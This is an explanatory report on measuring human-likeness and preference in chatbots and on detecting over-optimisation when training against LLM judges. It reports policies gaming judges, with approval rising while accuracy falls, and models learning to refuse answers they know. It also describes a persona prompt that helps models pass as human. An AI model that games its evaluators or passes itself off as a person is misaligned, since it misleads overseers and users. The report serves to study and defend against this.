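Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, measured human-likeness directly. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. A machine's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

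| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona prompt | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona prompt | 21% |

All the language models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. The persona prompt added the character of a laid-back, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses some slang, leaves out apostrophes and final full stops, and mostly answers in fewer than five words.

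The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more capable. Much of the prompt concerns surface style, but it also included an instruction not to show broad knowledge of the world, and saying "no idea" instead of answering a question changes the substance of a reply. Jones and Bergen didn't test these instructions separately, so we can't tell how much of the 37-point rise came from style. They chose this prompt because it did best of five in an exploratory study, so it came from a small search for whatever convinces people.

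The interrogators' explanations suggest that style mattered a lot. They most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Participants in HAL's human test gave similar reasons. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. However, people don't always know what swayed them, and many interrogators cited a gut feeling.

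Being judged human can have little to do with quality. Interrogators picked ELIZA as the human about as often as GPT-4o, which is a much better conversationalist. Some chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude or sarcastic.

Jones and Bergen doubt that simple tricks can explain GPT-4.5's success, because it had to seem more human than a real person in each game. This is a good argument that the model needed more than slang. An incoherent partner would presumably lose no matter how it punctuated its messages. But if both partners are coherent, style can still decide the result. A win rate so far above 50% means that GPT-4.5 fitted people's idea of a human better than many of the humans did.

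The same persona would make a poor adviser, because a chatbot that answers in under five words and avoids showing knowledge can't explain, for example, how to treat a cat for worms.

### Do people prefer a human-like tone?

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, tested whether people want assistants to sound human. Their metric, HumT, measures tone, not whether a text would pass as a person's. It uses the language model GPT-2 to compare how likely a text s is to follow "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is to follow "It said":

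HumT(s) = log [P(he or she said s) / P(it said s)].

"Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code gets a negative one. Four annotators labelled samples of text as human-like or not. They mostly agreed with one another, and the texts they labelled human-like scored higher on average.

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to five collections of preferences between replies. Three record people's choices between chatbots' replies. In the fourth, Reddit users voted on comments that other people had written, and in the fifth, GPT-4 judged chatbots' replies. In all five, the preferred replies scored lower on average than the rejected ones. The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, where the ratio inside the logarithm was about 4% lower for preferred replies. Greetings were an exception, with preferred replies scoring 3% higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

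Length may explain part of the result, because replies with high HumT scores tend to be shorter and people who compare chatbots' answers often favour longer ones. A reply that opens with "Happy to help!" may also come from a weaker model that gives a worse answer.

In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues deliberately made a model sound less human. They used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply was also the less human-like one. Some of these preferences came from GPT-4 and the rest from people. They then chose 500 prompts on which the new model, DumT, sounded clearly less human than the original, and had three people compare the replies to each. The majority preferred DumT for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is better evidence that making replies less human-like hardly reduces their appeal than that people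 dislike a human-like tone.

People also gave different reasons for their preferences. Some liked the original model because it was friendly and engaging. Others preferred DumT because they found it clearer and more informative, or because they objected to an AI apologising when it can't feel sorry. That objection matters for companion chatbots because stock sympathy like B's is one of the easiest human habits to copy.

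The paper also shows how tone can distort an automatic test. RewardBench checks whether a model prefers good replies to bad ones. In one of its mathematics sets, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model could do well by choosing answers without "I". The ordinary chat section has the opposite bias and tends to favour more human-like replies.

These results come mostly from general-purpose assistants, and Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people wanted more empathy from an emotional-support chatbot. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) adds to the case for warmth. It covers more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people and language models. The warmer a model seemed, the higher people rated it on every outcome, including how human-like it was. The models that seemed most human also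 seemed both capable and kind.

That conflicts less with HumT's results than it might seem to, because people may want an assistant to be considerate without wanting it to talk like a close friend. A reply can be kind without small talk or "I" statements, and HumT correlated only moderately with a measure of warm language (0.45) but much more strongly with language typical of a friend or partner (0.87).

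*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) warns that the behaviours some users value most, such as emotional understanding and sympathy, may also pose the greatest ethical risks. If so, asking users which reply they prefer won't reveal those risks. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) treats a high HumT score as a sign that a reply encourages users to think of the system as human, not as a mark of quality.

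### Length, formatting and tone in preference rankings

Public rankings of chatbots provide much larger samples of human preference. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Scale AI runs a similar ranking inside its own chat application.

Length strongly affects these votes. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured well-formatted answers and those that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer. The wait itself doesn't improve the text, although slower models may also write better answers.

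Style leaves much of people's preference between answers unexplained. The blogger ascl1u tried to predict the winners of about 98,000 Arena comparisons from 11 features such as word count, bullet points and hedging, without using the meaning of the answers. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. This probably overstates the role of style, because longer answers often contain more information.

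People comparing assistants' answers usually prefer longer ones, but HAL's largest weight rewards brief, casual messages, and the winning persona in the Turing test rarely wrote more than a few words. Training a model to do better on either human-likeness or preference could therefore make it do worse on the other.

Voters seem to prefer replies with an emotional tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Arena used an LLM to classify the tone of each chatbot's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

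This is hard to reconcile with HumT's finding that people preferred slightly less warm replies, because HumT's data included votes from the same platform. The two analyses used different measures and different generations of chatbots, and neither varied the tone while keeping the content fixed. Either result could be due to which models happened to write warmly at the time.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

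Arena's rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and predicts the probability that chatbot i beats chatbot j as

σ(βᵢ − βⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in style to the prediction. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + γz), with z = (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ) / (ℓᵢ + ℓⱼ).

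Here ℓ is the length of an answer in tokens, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers are short. The full version also includes headers, bold text and lists. Chatbots' answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so the regression can estimate γ from how votes change with length while also estimating each chatbot's strength.

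Suppose one chatbot beats another 64% of the time, which corresponds to a value of 0.58 inside σ. Its answers have 300 tokens and its rival's have 150, so z is 1/3. If γ is 1.2, length contributes 0.40 and the difference in strength accounts for the other 0.18. The adjusted model predicts that the first chatbot would win only 54% of the time if their answers were equally long.

Length mattered much more than formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In Scale AI's September 2025 ranking, controls for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

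When Arena added tone and emoji to its regression in 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena then changed its policies. The case shows that developers can optimise for human votes just as they can for an automatic metric.

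If a chatbot writes longer answers because it includes necessary warnings, the regression adjustment may treat some of the warnings' value as an effect of length. It also can't remove the influence of features it leaves out, such as slang or fake typos. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that their analysis is observational and propose randomised trials. These trials could rewrite answers in another style, as in the substitution test.

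Style effects also vary with the task, so a correction that suits one kind of conversation may not suit another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform stopped adjusting its default search ranking for style in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena used the same regression method to correct two other biases in votes from ongoing chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

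Arena now also checks accuracy directly. *Factuality in the Arena* (2026) describes extracting more than 2 million factual claims from chatbots' answers and using search agents to estimate whether each was true. The agents estimated that about 87% of the claims in ordinary chat were true. Across models, preference and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the models that people liked best did worse as accuracy was given more weight. Users can now choose a ranking in which accuracy has a weight of 25%.

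This is the clearest current evidence that preference votes miss something users need. Accuracy isn't the same as quality either, since a chatbot can avoid false claims by saying nothing informative. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rank models on accuracy alone. The checks also cover only claims that an agent can verify online, so they would catch a wrong date but not a suggestion that is true but useless.

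### When human-likeness is the right target

A simulated user exists to predict what will happen with real users, so it should be as forgetful, vague or rude as they are. Zhu and colleagues' simulator became better at predicting chatbots' failures as it became more realistic.

Even for simulated users, a developer shouldn't just maximise the share of people who think each message is human. The users also need to vary as real ones do. A company could fill its tests with terse 19-year-olds who all pass as human, and never find out how its system handles a customer who writes four paragraphs. A tester looking for rare, dangerous failures may even want deliberately unrealistic users, with more hostile or confused customers than the company would normally meet. This can be reasonable as long as nobody uses the results to estimate how often failures will occur.

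Simulated patients help medical students learn to get a clear history from someone who is frightened, rambling or embarrassed, and a patient who lists every symptom in order won't teach that. But a beginner may learn more from a simplified patient. How well students later do with real patients matters more than how realistic the simulated patient seemed.

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) measures how well people communicate empathy when they practise with language models. Human raters and LLM evaluators ranked 150 conversations similarly (Spearman correlation 0.85). The LLM evaluators scored the conversations against established principles of empathic communication, not on whether they sounded human. The correlation supports using these scores to predict which conversations people prefer, but it doesn't show that a more human-like practice partner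 teaches more.

Someone asking for advice wants it to be correct, complete and clear. The best argument for a human manner is that advice only helps if people take it in and act on it. A frightened cat owner may ignore a cold list of instructions. Suppose a warmer tone persuades 30 more people out of every 100 to follow a chatbot's advice. If the advice is right 90% of the time, 27 of them benefit and 3 are misled. If it is right only 40% of the time, 12 benefit and 18 are misled. Warmth increases both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, so the advice itself still has to be checked.

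How well a tutoring system teaches depends largely on which people it imitates. Good tutors notice why a pupil made a mistake and ask a question that exposes the reason, and a system that learned to do the same would probably teach better. But ordinary tutors also lose patience, forget last week's lesson and give away the answer. Helping pupils learn would be a better target than human-likeness, with expert tutors as a source of examples.

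The case for human-likeness as a goal in itself is weakest in customer support. A customer with a wrong bill mainly wants it corrected. A natural conversational style may help people explain an unusual problem, and an apology can calm someone down, but neither requires the customer to believe that a person is typing. Jones and Bergen warn that some of the worst harms may occur when people don't know they are talking to an AI, and a company that trained its system to pass as human would make that confusion more likely.

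### What human ratings can settle

Asking people is the natural way to test whether a chatbot seems human, but the result depends on who judges. With the persona prompt, Llama 3.1 405B won 65% of the time when online workers judged, but only 45% when undergraduates did. The undergraduates may have had an advantage because they could ask about things that students at the same university would know. A developer who wants to simulate students should ask students to judge.

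Ratings can also show which reply people prefer in a given setting, once they are corrected for biases such as answer position. LLM judges are not a safe replacement for human raters, even though they sometimes recognise human writing as well as people do. Arena reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026) that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

Ratings are least reliable as evidence that a reply was good for the user, and bad ratings are more informative than good ones. Gandhi and colleagues' judge-trained models won no comparisons with real replies, and the failure was obvious to anyone who read the models' replies. If people had preferred the trained models, the reason might have been better content, a friendlier tone or extra length, and they could still have missed an error such as a wrong dose of worming medicine.

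The question raters are asked therefore matters as much as the number of raters. A metric that ranks B first might agree well with people guessing which reply a human wrote, but poorly with people choosing which reply they would rather receive. To find out whether A helped, someone would have to ask the owner a few days later whether the shelters had the cat.

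## How to detect over-optimisation in a dialogue system

Human evaluation is the best available check on a dialogue metric, but it makes sense to run quicker tests first. A developer can test the metric itself in a day or two, before training anything. Tracking a policy during training takes more work, and only long conversations with real users show whether the finished chatbot remembers what they tell it.

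### Before training: replies that should score badly

Take a few hundred recorded conversations and cut each one just before a person's reply. Score that reply alongside three bad ones:

- the user's last message, copied
- a fixed reply, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that. What happened?"
- a person's reply from a different conversation

The first two resemble strategies that Deriu and colleagues' policies learned. The third shows when a judge ignores the context. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this weakness by swapping messages between conversations.

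Besides comparing average scores, the developer should count how often each bad reply scores at least as high as the human one, as Vasselli and colleagues did. A fixed reply might score well below human replies on average but still beat them in 30% of contexts, where a policy could exploit the metric. Someone should also read the bad replies that score this high, because a fixed reply such as "What happened?" is sometimes a good one.

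A script can generate all these replies, so the test takes little more work than running the metric. However, it covers only the exploits somebody thought of. For example, some of Deriu and colleagues' policies filled templates with words from the context, and few people would have guessed those templates.

Best-of-n selection can reveal other ways to game the metric. The developer draws, say, 64 replies to each context from the untrained model and reads the highest-scoring reply for each of 100 contexts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that selection alone can reveal a large gap between a judge's approval and actual quality. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them. With one program per problem, the share it approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. When it chose the program it rated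 highest of the 16, the gap was 59 points, although the chosen programs passed the tests only slightly more often (29% compared with 27%).

A developer can know a metric's weaknesses without knowing which one a policy will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a way to predict this for LLM judges that mark answers to mathematics problems. For each kind of bad answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", they multiplied how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it to get a score they call "exposure". The idea is that a policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it and is sometimes rewarded for it.

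The policy learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first exploit had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Measuring how often the policy wrote each bad answer took 4,000 samples, about 5% of what a single training run generates.

Suppose a chatbot uses a stock condolence in 20% of its replies, and the judge overrates 30% of those. It also writes a string of exclamation marks once in 10,000 replies, and the judge overrates 90% of those. In a training step with 256 replies, the condolence would receive about 15 undeserved rewards on average, and the exclamation marks about 0.02. The condolence is therefore the exploit to worry about first, even though the judge is three times as likely to overrate a reply with the exclamation marks.

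Applying the method to conversation requires someone to decide which condolences the judge overrates, because there is no answer key. Lyu and colleagues first had to fine-tune their mathematics policies to write the bad answers, which the policies almost never produced on their own, but chatbots already produce stock sympathy without such training. The policies exploited their judges only on hard problems, where few of their other answers earned a reward and an accepted exploit scored well above the rest of its group. A developer should therefore include contexts in which the chatbot rarely scores well.

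### Pairs that change only style or only substance

Developers can run the substitution test routinely. For each of about 200 good replies, they write one version that changes only the style and another that changes only the substance, then compare the effects on the score. The scores below are invented.

| Version of reply A | What changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no. Has anyone checked the shelters near you?" | nothing | 0.70 |
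| "I am sorry to hear that. Have you contacted the animal shelters in your area?" | style | 0.40 |
| "Oh no. Has anyone watched the football near you?" | substance | 0.60 |

Making the reply formal lowers the score by 0.30, while making it useless lowers the score by only 0.10. If the averages over 200 replies were the same, a policy could gain three times as much from fixing its tone as from fixing its content.

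The same pairs also show how often the metric ranks the flawed version higher. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built 1,203 such pairs, each with a sound answer and one that kept its length, structure and tone but contained a single flaw. Many cover legal and compliance questions. Eight open reward models ranked the sound answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

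Some results were much worse than those averages. When the flaw was a missing caveat, one model scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time. A companion chatbot trained on a score like that could learn to say "She'll come back" when the honest reply would be "She might". Bigger reward models weren't reliably better. One with 20 billion parameters averaged 80%, while one with 3 billion averaged 83%.

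An LLM can write most of the pairs, but people have to check them. For the legal questions, two attorneys wrote or revised the sound answers, GPT-5-mini added the flaws, and three law students reviewed the results. Pairs about everyday conversation need less expertise, so a few days' work might be enough.

Before running the test, the developer has to decide how each edit should affect the score. Vasselli and colleagues counted a judge as failing when it gave a reply the same score with and without punctuation, which several LLM judges did in 21% to 39% of cases. In a metric for a companion chatbot, however, ignoring missing punctuation is arguably a strength.

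Most published reply pairs cover single questions. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, and notes that its restriction to single-turn English questions may miss how these biases behave in longer conversations. A dialogue developer should add flaws that only the context reveals, such as the system forgetting a cat's name mentioned earlier. The pairs are also worth rebuilding from the trained policy's replies, because these may combine features that nobody thought to edit at the start.

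### During training: what to measure at each checkpoint

The developer should save the policy at several points and have each version reply to the same few hundred contexts, none of which appeared in training. The training metric, a held-out judge and human raters then score the replies.

When an answer key exists, tracking the reward alongside the share of right answers can reveal over-optimisation. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) describes small models trained on school mathematics problems with an LLM judge's approval as their only reward. In one set-up, the judge's approval rate for answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91% over 150 training steps, while the share of right answers fell from 33% to 25%.

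The models' accuracy during training was also misleading. It rose in 11 of 12 set-ups, but their single most probable answers to new problems hardly improved. Wang found that, in the four cases he examined, the models had mostly learned to pick their existing best answer more consistently. Something similar could make a chatbot's ratings rise early in training. A fair comparison would also sample the starting model's replies with less randomness, which requires no training and might produce the same improvement.

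Human raters need a careful set-up, and *ToolTurns* (2026) describes a good one for comparing two versions of a simulated user's message. Raters saw the conversation so far, then the two versions, unlabelled and in random order. They followed criteria fixed in advance, starting with whether the message used what the assistant had provided. The instructions excluded length, as well as any politeness that didn't reflect what the assistant had said or done. Raters may still favour longer messages without noticing, so it helps to check afterwards whether length predicts their choices.

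Mehri and colleagues cite evidence that the same person's ratings may vary from day to day with their mood, and that raters agree more when they compare replies than when they score each one on a fixed scale. Mixing replies from all the checkpoints into every session prevents a rater's bad mood from lowering the scores of only one checkpoint.

### Warning signs that need no raters

Several statistics cost almost nothing to compute at every checkpoint, and real human replies to the same contexts provide a baseline for each:

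- **Length:** the median and the spread. A policy that always writes eight words has a problem even if eight is the human median.
- **Repeated openings:** the share of replies that begin with the most common three words.
- **Diversity across contexts:** how much replies to different messages resemble one another. One way to measure this is to move the policy's replies into the wrong conversations and have a judge that sees the context rescore them. If their scores barely drop, the replies have become generic.
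- **Variation in single traits:** whether ratings for something like brevity or follow-up questions have bunched around one value.

Hasan and colleagues used the last of these to inspect their HAL-trained model. After training, its ratings bunched together on at least four traits and spread out on two others, including slang. An average would not show these changes. If people's ratings for brevity range from 2 to 5 depending on what they are talking about, a chatbot that always gets a 4 may have the right average and still be brief when the user needs an explanation.

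Scores above those of real human replies are another warning sign. If a metric measures resemblance to people, a policy shouldn't score much higher than people do, which is why Wang and colleagues capped the reward in Turing-RL. *MIMESIS* (2026), which describes a user simulator, reports how far a judge's accuracy is from 50% in either direction, so a simulator gets no credit for seeming more human than real people. The warning doesn't apply to metrics of helpfulness, because people in recorded chats often write careless replies that a good chatbot should improve on.

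*MIMESIS* also shows why one measure of human-likeness isn't enough. Claude Opus 5 was rated higher than the 9-billion-parameter simulator for matching users' writing style (3.92 vs. 3.70 out of 5), but the simulator's conversations were harder to tell from real ones.

A policy can be over-optimised even when statistics such as reply length look normal. In one of Wang's set-ups, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the other answers 183. Zhou found that the wrong answers his judge accepted became shorter with training and were cleanly structured, but contained bad arithmetic. The equivalent in conversation would be a reply of ordinary length and varied wording that gives the wrong dose of worming medicine.

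### A worked example: where to stop

The numbers in this table are invented. A developer trains a companion chatbot on a human-likeness metric and saves five checkpoints. For each checkpoint, 800 raters each see a different context and compare the checkpoint's reply with the starting model's. A held-out judge makes the same comparisons.

| | Metric score | Win rate, held-out judge | Win rate, people | Median words | Most common opening |
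|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | – | – | 38 | 5% |
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.48 | 54% | 54% | 30 | 6% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.57 | 60% | 59% | 22 | 8% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 0.64 | 64% | 62% | 17 | 12% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.71 | 66% | 56% | 11 | 31% |
| Checkpoint 5 | 0.78 | 65% | 44% | 7 | 58% |
| Real human replies | 0.66 | – | – | 14 | 4% |

A developer who trusted the metric would release checkpoint 5, which people like less than the model that training began with. With the held-out judge, they would choose checkpoint 4. The judge's win rate does stop climbing, but this is a late and weak sign that something has changed.

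The cheap warning signs work better here. At checkpoint 4, the policy scores higher than real people on the metric for the first time, and nearly a third of its replies begin the same way. Such signs won't always be this clear in real runs, but developers can use them to decide when to pay for more ratings.

People's ratings peak at checkpoint 3. With 800 comparisons, each human win rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two win rates has a margin of nearly 5 points. So the 6-point drop from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4 is probably real, but the 3-point rise from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3 may be noise.

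Checkpoint 3 is the best guess, but checkpoint 2 is safer. It is almost as popular and has drifted less from the starting model, so it has had less opportunity to develop faults that a rater wouldn't notice in a single reply. Testing both live would be a better use of money than collecting more ratings of single replies, which would take roughly 2,000 direct comparisons to separate them.

The winner's 62% is also likely to be slightly too high, because picking the best of five noisy results favours those that are high by chance. The developer should retest the winner with new contexts and raters. The held-out judge is no longer held out once its scores have helped choose a checkpoint, so the developer should use a different judge for the final report.

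### How many ratings it takes

Suppose a policy's true win rate against its starting model is 45%, so training has made it slightly worse. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two models are equally good. The number of independent judgements needed is

n = [(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.45 · 0.55)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

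The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the 0.05 is the difference between the two win rates. At a minute each, 780 comparisons take 13 hours. Detecting a win rate of 40% takes about 190 comparisons, but detecting one of 48% takes about 4,900. Small tests can detect a collapse, such as the 0% win rate of Gandhi and colleagues' judge-trained models, but not a slow decline.

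Comparing two checkpoints directly takes fewer judgements than comparing each with a shared opponent. If one wins 50% of its comparisons with the starting model and the other wins 45%, showing that they differ takes about 1,560 judgements for each checkpoint, or more than 3,100 in total. Showing raters the two checkpoints' replies side by side takes about 780.

Several ratings of the same item count for less than the same number of ratings of different items. If a policy happens to write an excellent reply about the cat, all six raters will probably choose it, and the last five add little information about the policy's other replies. With m ratings per item and a correlation of ρ between ratings of the same item, N ratings are worth about

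N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, six ratings each for 100 items are worth 300 independent judgements, not 600. Even an unlimited number of raters could never make those 100 items worth more than 500, which falls short of the 780 needed.

In Wang and colleagues' human test, repeated ratings of the same items gave less precision than the same number of independent judgements would have. Each condition had 600 judgements, six for each of 100 items. If these had been independent, the margin of error would have been 4 points. It was 5 points for the Turing-trained chat model, equivalent to about 380 independent judgements, and 6.1 points for the model before reinforcement learning, equivalent to about 260. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to rate more contexts once each, plus a small set several times to measure how much raters disagree. Ratings from the same person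 are also correlated, so 780 judgements from five people give a less precise estimate than 780 from a hundred.

### After training: questions that style can't answer

Testing a chatbot on recorded conversations doesn't reveal how it handles its own earlier mistakes, because people wrote the previous turns and mostly kept track of the conversation. The finished chatbot should therefore be tested in live conversations long enough for it to lose track of earlier turns. In HAL's live test, participants only had to exchange two turns with each chatbot, which is enough to judge tone but not memory.

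Mehri and colleagues describe a method that inserts questions into a conversation about facts and opinions mentioned earlier, then has people or a model check whether the answers are consistent. A tester could use questions like these:

- **Memory:** The tester says on the second turn that the cat, Miso, ran away on Sunday. On the fifteenth, the tester mentions that it's now Thursday and asks how many days she has been gone.
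- **Consistency:** The tester asks the chatbot early on whether it has ever had a pet, and asks again in different words ten turns later.
- **Task success:** The tester tries to get a plan for finding the cat, and a checklist written beforehand records whether it included phoning the shelters.

A reply to the first question passes if it gives the correct answer, four days, in any writing style, so "idk lol, ages" fails. The starting model should go through the same scripts to show what training changed.

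An overall score can hide a serious loss in one area. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, when tested on new questions about former states, Llama refused to name 98% of the capitals it had previously given correctly. It still named the capitals of present-day countries.

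Under strict judges, the models refused known answers no more often overall than under equally strict random rejections, so the usual accuracy and refusal rates looked normal. With the words "I don't know" blocked, the model gave the right capital 94% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

A human-likeness judge might score detailed medical answers as machine-like. A companion chatbot trained on those scores could then learn to avoid answering medical questions while chatting normally on other topics. Testers should therefore report results by topic. When a chatbot fails on one, they can also ask it directly for a full answer to see whether it has lost the knowledge or just stopped using it.

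Gaming can also vary between runs of the same experiment. When Zhou repeated one experiment five times with a Gemma model, the model gamed the judge in three of the runs. A single run without gaming is therefore weak evidence that the metric is safe to train on again.

Live testing takes the most time, since 200 conversations of 15 minutes take 50 hours before anyone scores them. Simulated users can hold thousands more, but if the company trained them on a similar human-likeness score, they may not react to the faults the test is meant to detect.

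### When a held-out judge shares the blind spot

A held-out judge, meaning a model that wasn't used in training, costs far less than human raters, so developers will be tempted to rely on one. It is good at detecting exploits that depend on one judge's quirks. For example, the long-winded replies reported by Gandhi and colleagues worked less well on Claude than on the small judge used in training. But a held-out judge detects exploits poorly when they fool both judges for the same reason.

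In Zhou's main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. It graded its own answers without an answer key and then trained on those grades. The share of answers it marked correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%.

Other judges, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

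| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |

A developer watching any of these judges would have concluded that the policy was improving. Zhou's explanation is that a judge without an answer key scores how plausible an answer looks, so plausible mistakes score well with every such judge. Most judges of open conversation never have an answer key.

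Agreement between LLM judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, reports that two LLM judges from different companies agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a set of mostly difficult cases that people had also labelled, the judges agreed on 23, but their label differed from the human one in five of those.

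Checking a judge against human labels on a few examples can also give false confidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case where developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a small subset. On the full set, it matched only 51.9% of the time. In the same project, the prompt optimiser learned to start every explanation with a stock opening full of terms the judge favoured.

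In Zhou's experiments, the judge could solve the problems itself, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject anything uncertain. Making it write down its own answer before using the one it was judging cut this to 1.2%, even though the other answer was still in view.

This fix needs a judge that can do the task, and on the coding problems it made the smallest judge worse. The judge must also be able to compare the answers, so the fix suits the question about how long Miso has been gone but not the choice between sympathy and advice. For open conversation, a judge could instead write down what a good reply should accomplish before seeing any candidates. Zhou mentions committing to criteria beforehand as future work, but it may not transfer well because a reply can be good in ways the judge didn't list.

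### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

**Retraining the judge** on the policy's latest replies still has the best support, mainly from Wolf and colleagues' four rounds of retraining and from the distillation experiment in which only the frozen judge failed. However, retraining requires new labels, and if another LLM supplies them, the retrained judge can miss the same flaws that LLM misses.

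**Judges that see the context** are close to a requirement for dialogue, as Echo-N1 showed when its context-free judge was gamed. It isn't clear how much gaming they prevent.

Capping the reward limits a policy's incentive to seem more human than people do, but the policy can still reach the cap by gaming the metric. The evidence for capping is indirect because Turing-RL combined its cap with a length penalty and a strong judge.

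**Length bands** and other rules work against the exploit they target. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs in which a policy had exploited its judge, adding a rule that rejected one bad pattern. In all four, the policy exploited a different pattern. Gandhi and colleagues found the same with their filters. Rules are easy to add and worth having, but a policy that stays within the length band may still be exploiting the judge in another way.

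**Ensembles** of judges have done poorly in recent tests. Zhou accepted an answer only if judges from three model families all approved it. In the most favourable run, the trio still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Using the trio as the training reward made this worse, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges. Their joint acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and acceptance by a larger judge that wasn't part of the reward rose from 56% to 85%. Yue and Vance had five judges vote, but their models still lost 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, because the judges rejected the same answers. An ensemble should help more when its members check different things, for example when one checks facts and another checks whether the reply fits the context.

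**Repairing the metric** shows promise. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that retraining reward models on pairs that isolate a bias brings their preferences closer to people's. Liu and colleagues propose a method that needs no retraining. Many reward models compute their score as w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the conversation and reply, and w is a list of weights. The researchers find the directions in which h moves when a flawed answer fools the model, then subtract the part of w that points in those directions:

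new w = w − αPw,

where P picks out those directions and α sets the strength of the edit. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, this raised the rate at which models preferred the sound answer by 21 points on average, about 14 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. The gains come from fixed pairs with the same kinds of flaw as those used for the repair. Lyu and colleagues' four repeated runs suggest that a policy trained on a repaired model would look for another flaw.

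**Early stopping** works only if training improves the system before making it worse. In the worked example, training first made the chatbot better, so stopping at the right time kept the benefit. Wang's experiments had little benefit to keep, since across 12 combinations of judge and policy, average accuracy on new problems never rose more than 4 points above its starting level at any checkpoint. With the weakest judge, it fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, it gained about 5 points, so at least for that model the judge was the problem. Better judges limited the damage. With the strongest one, accuracy ended where it had started, but the policy still learned to get about half of its wrong answers accepted.
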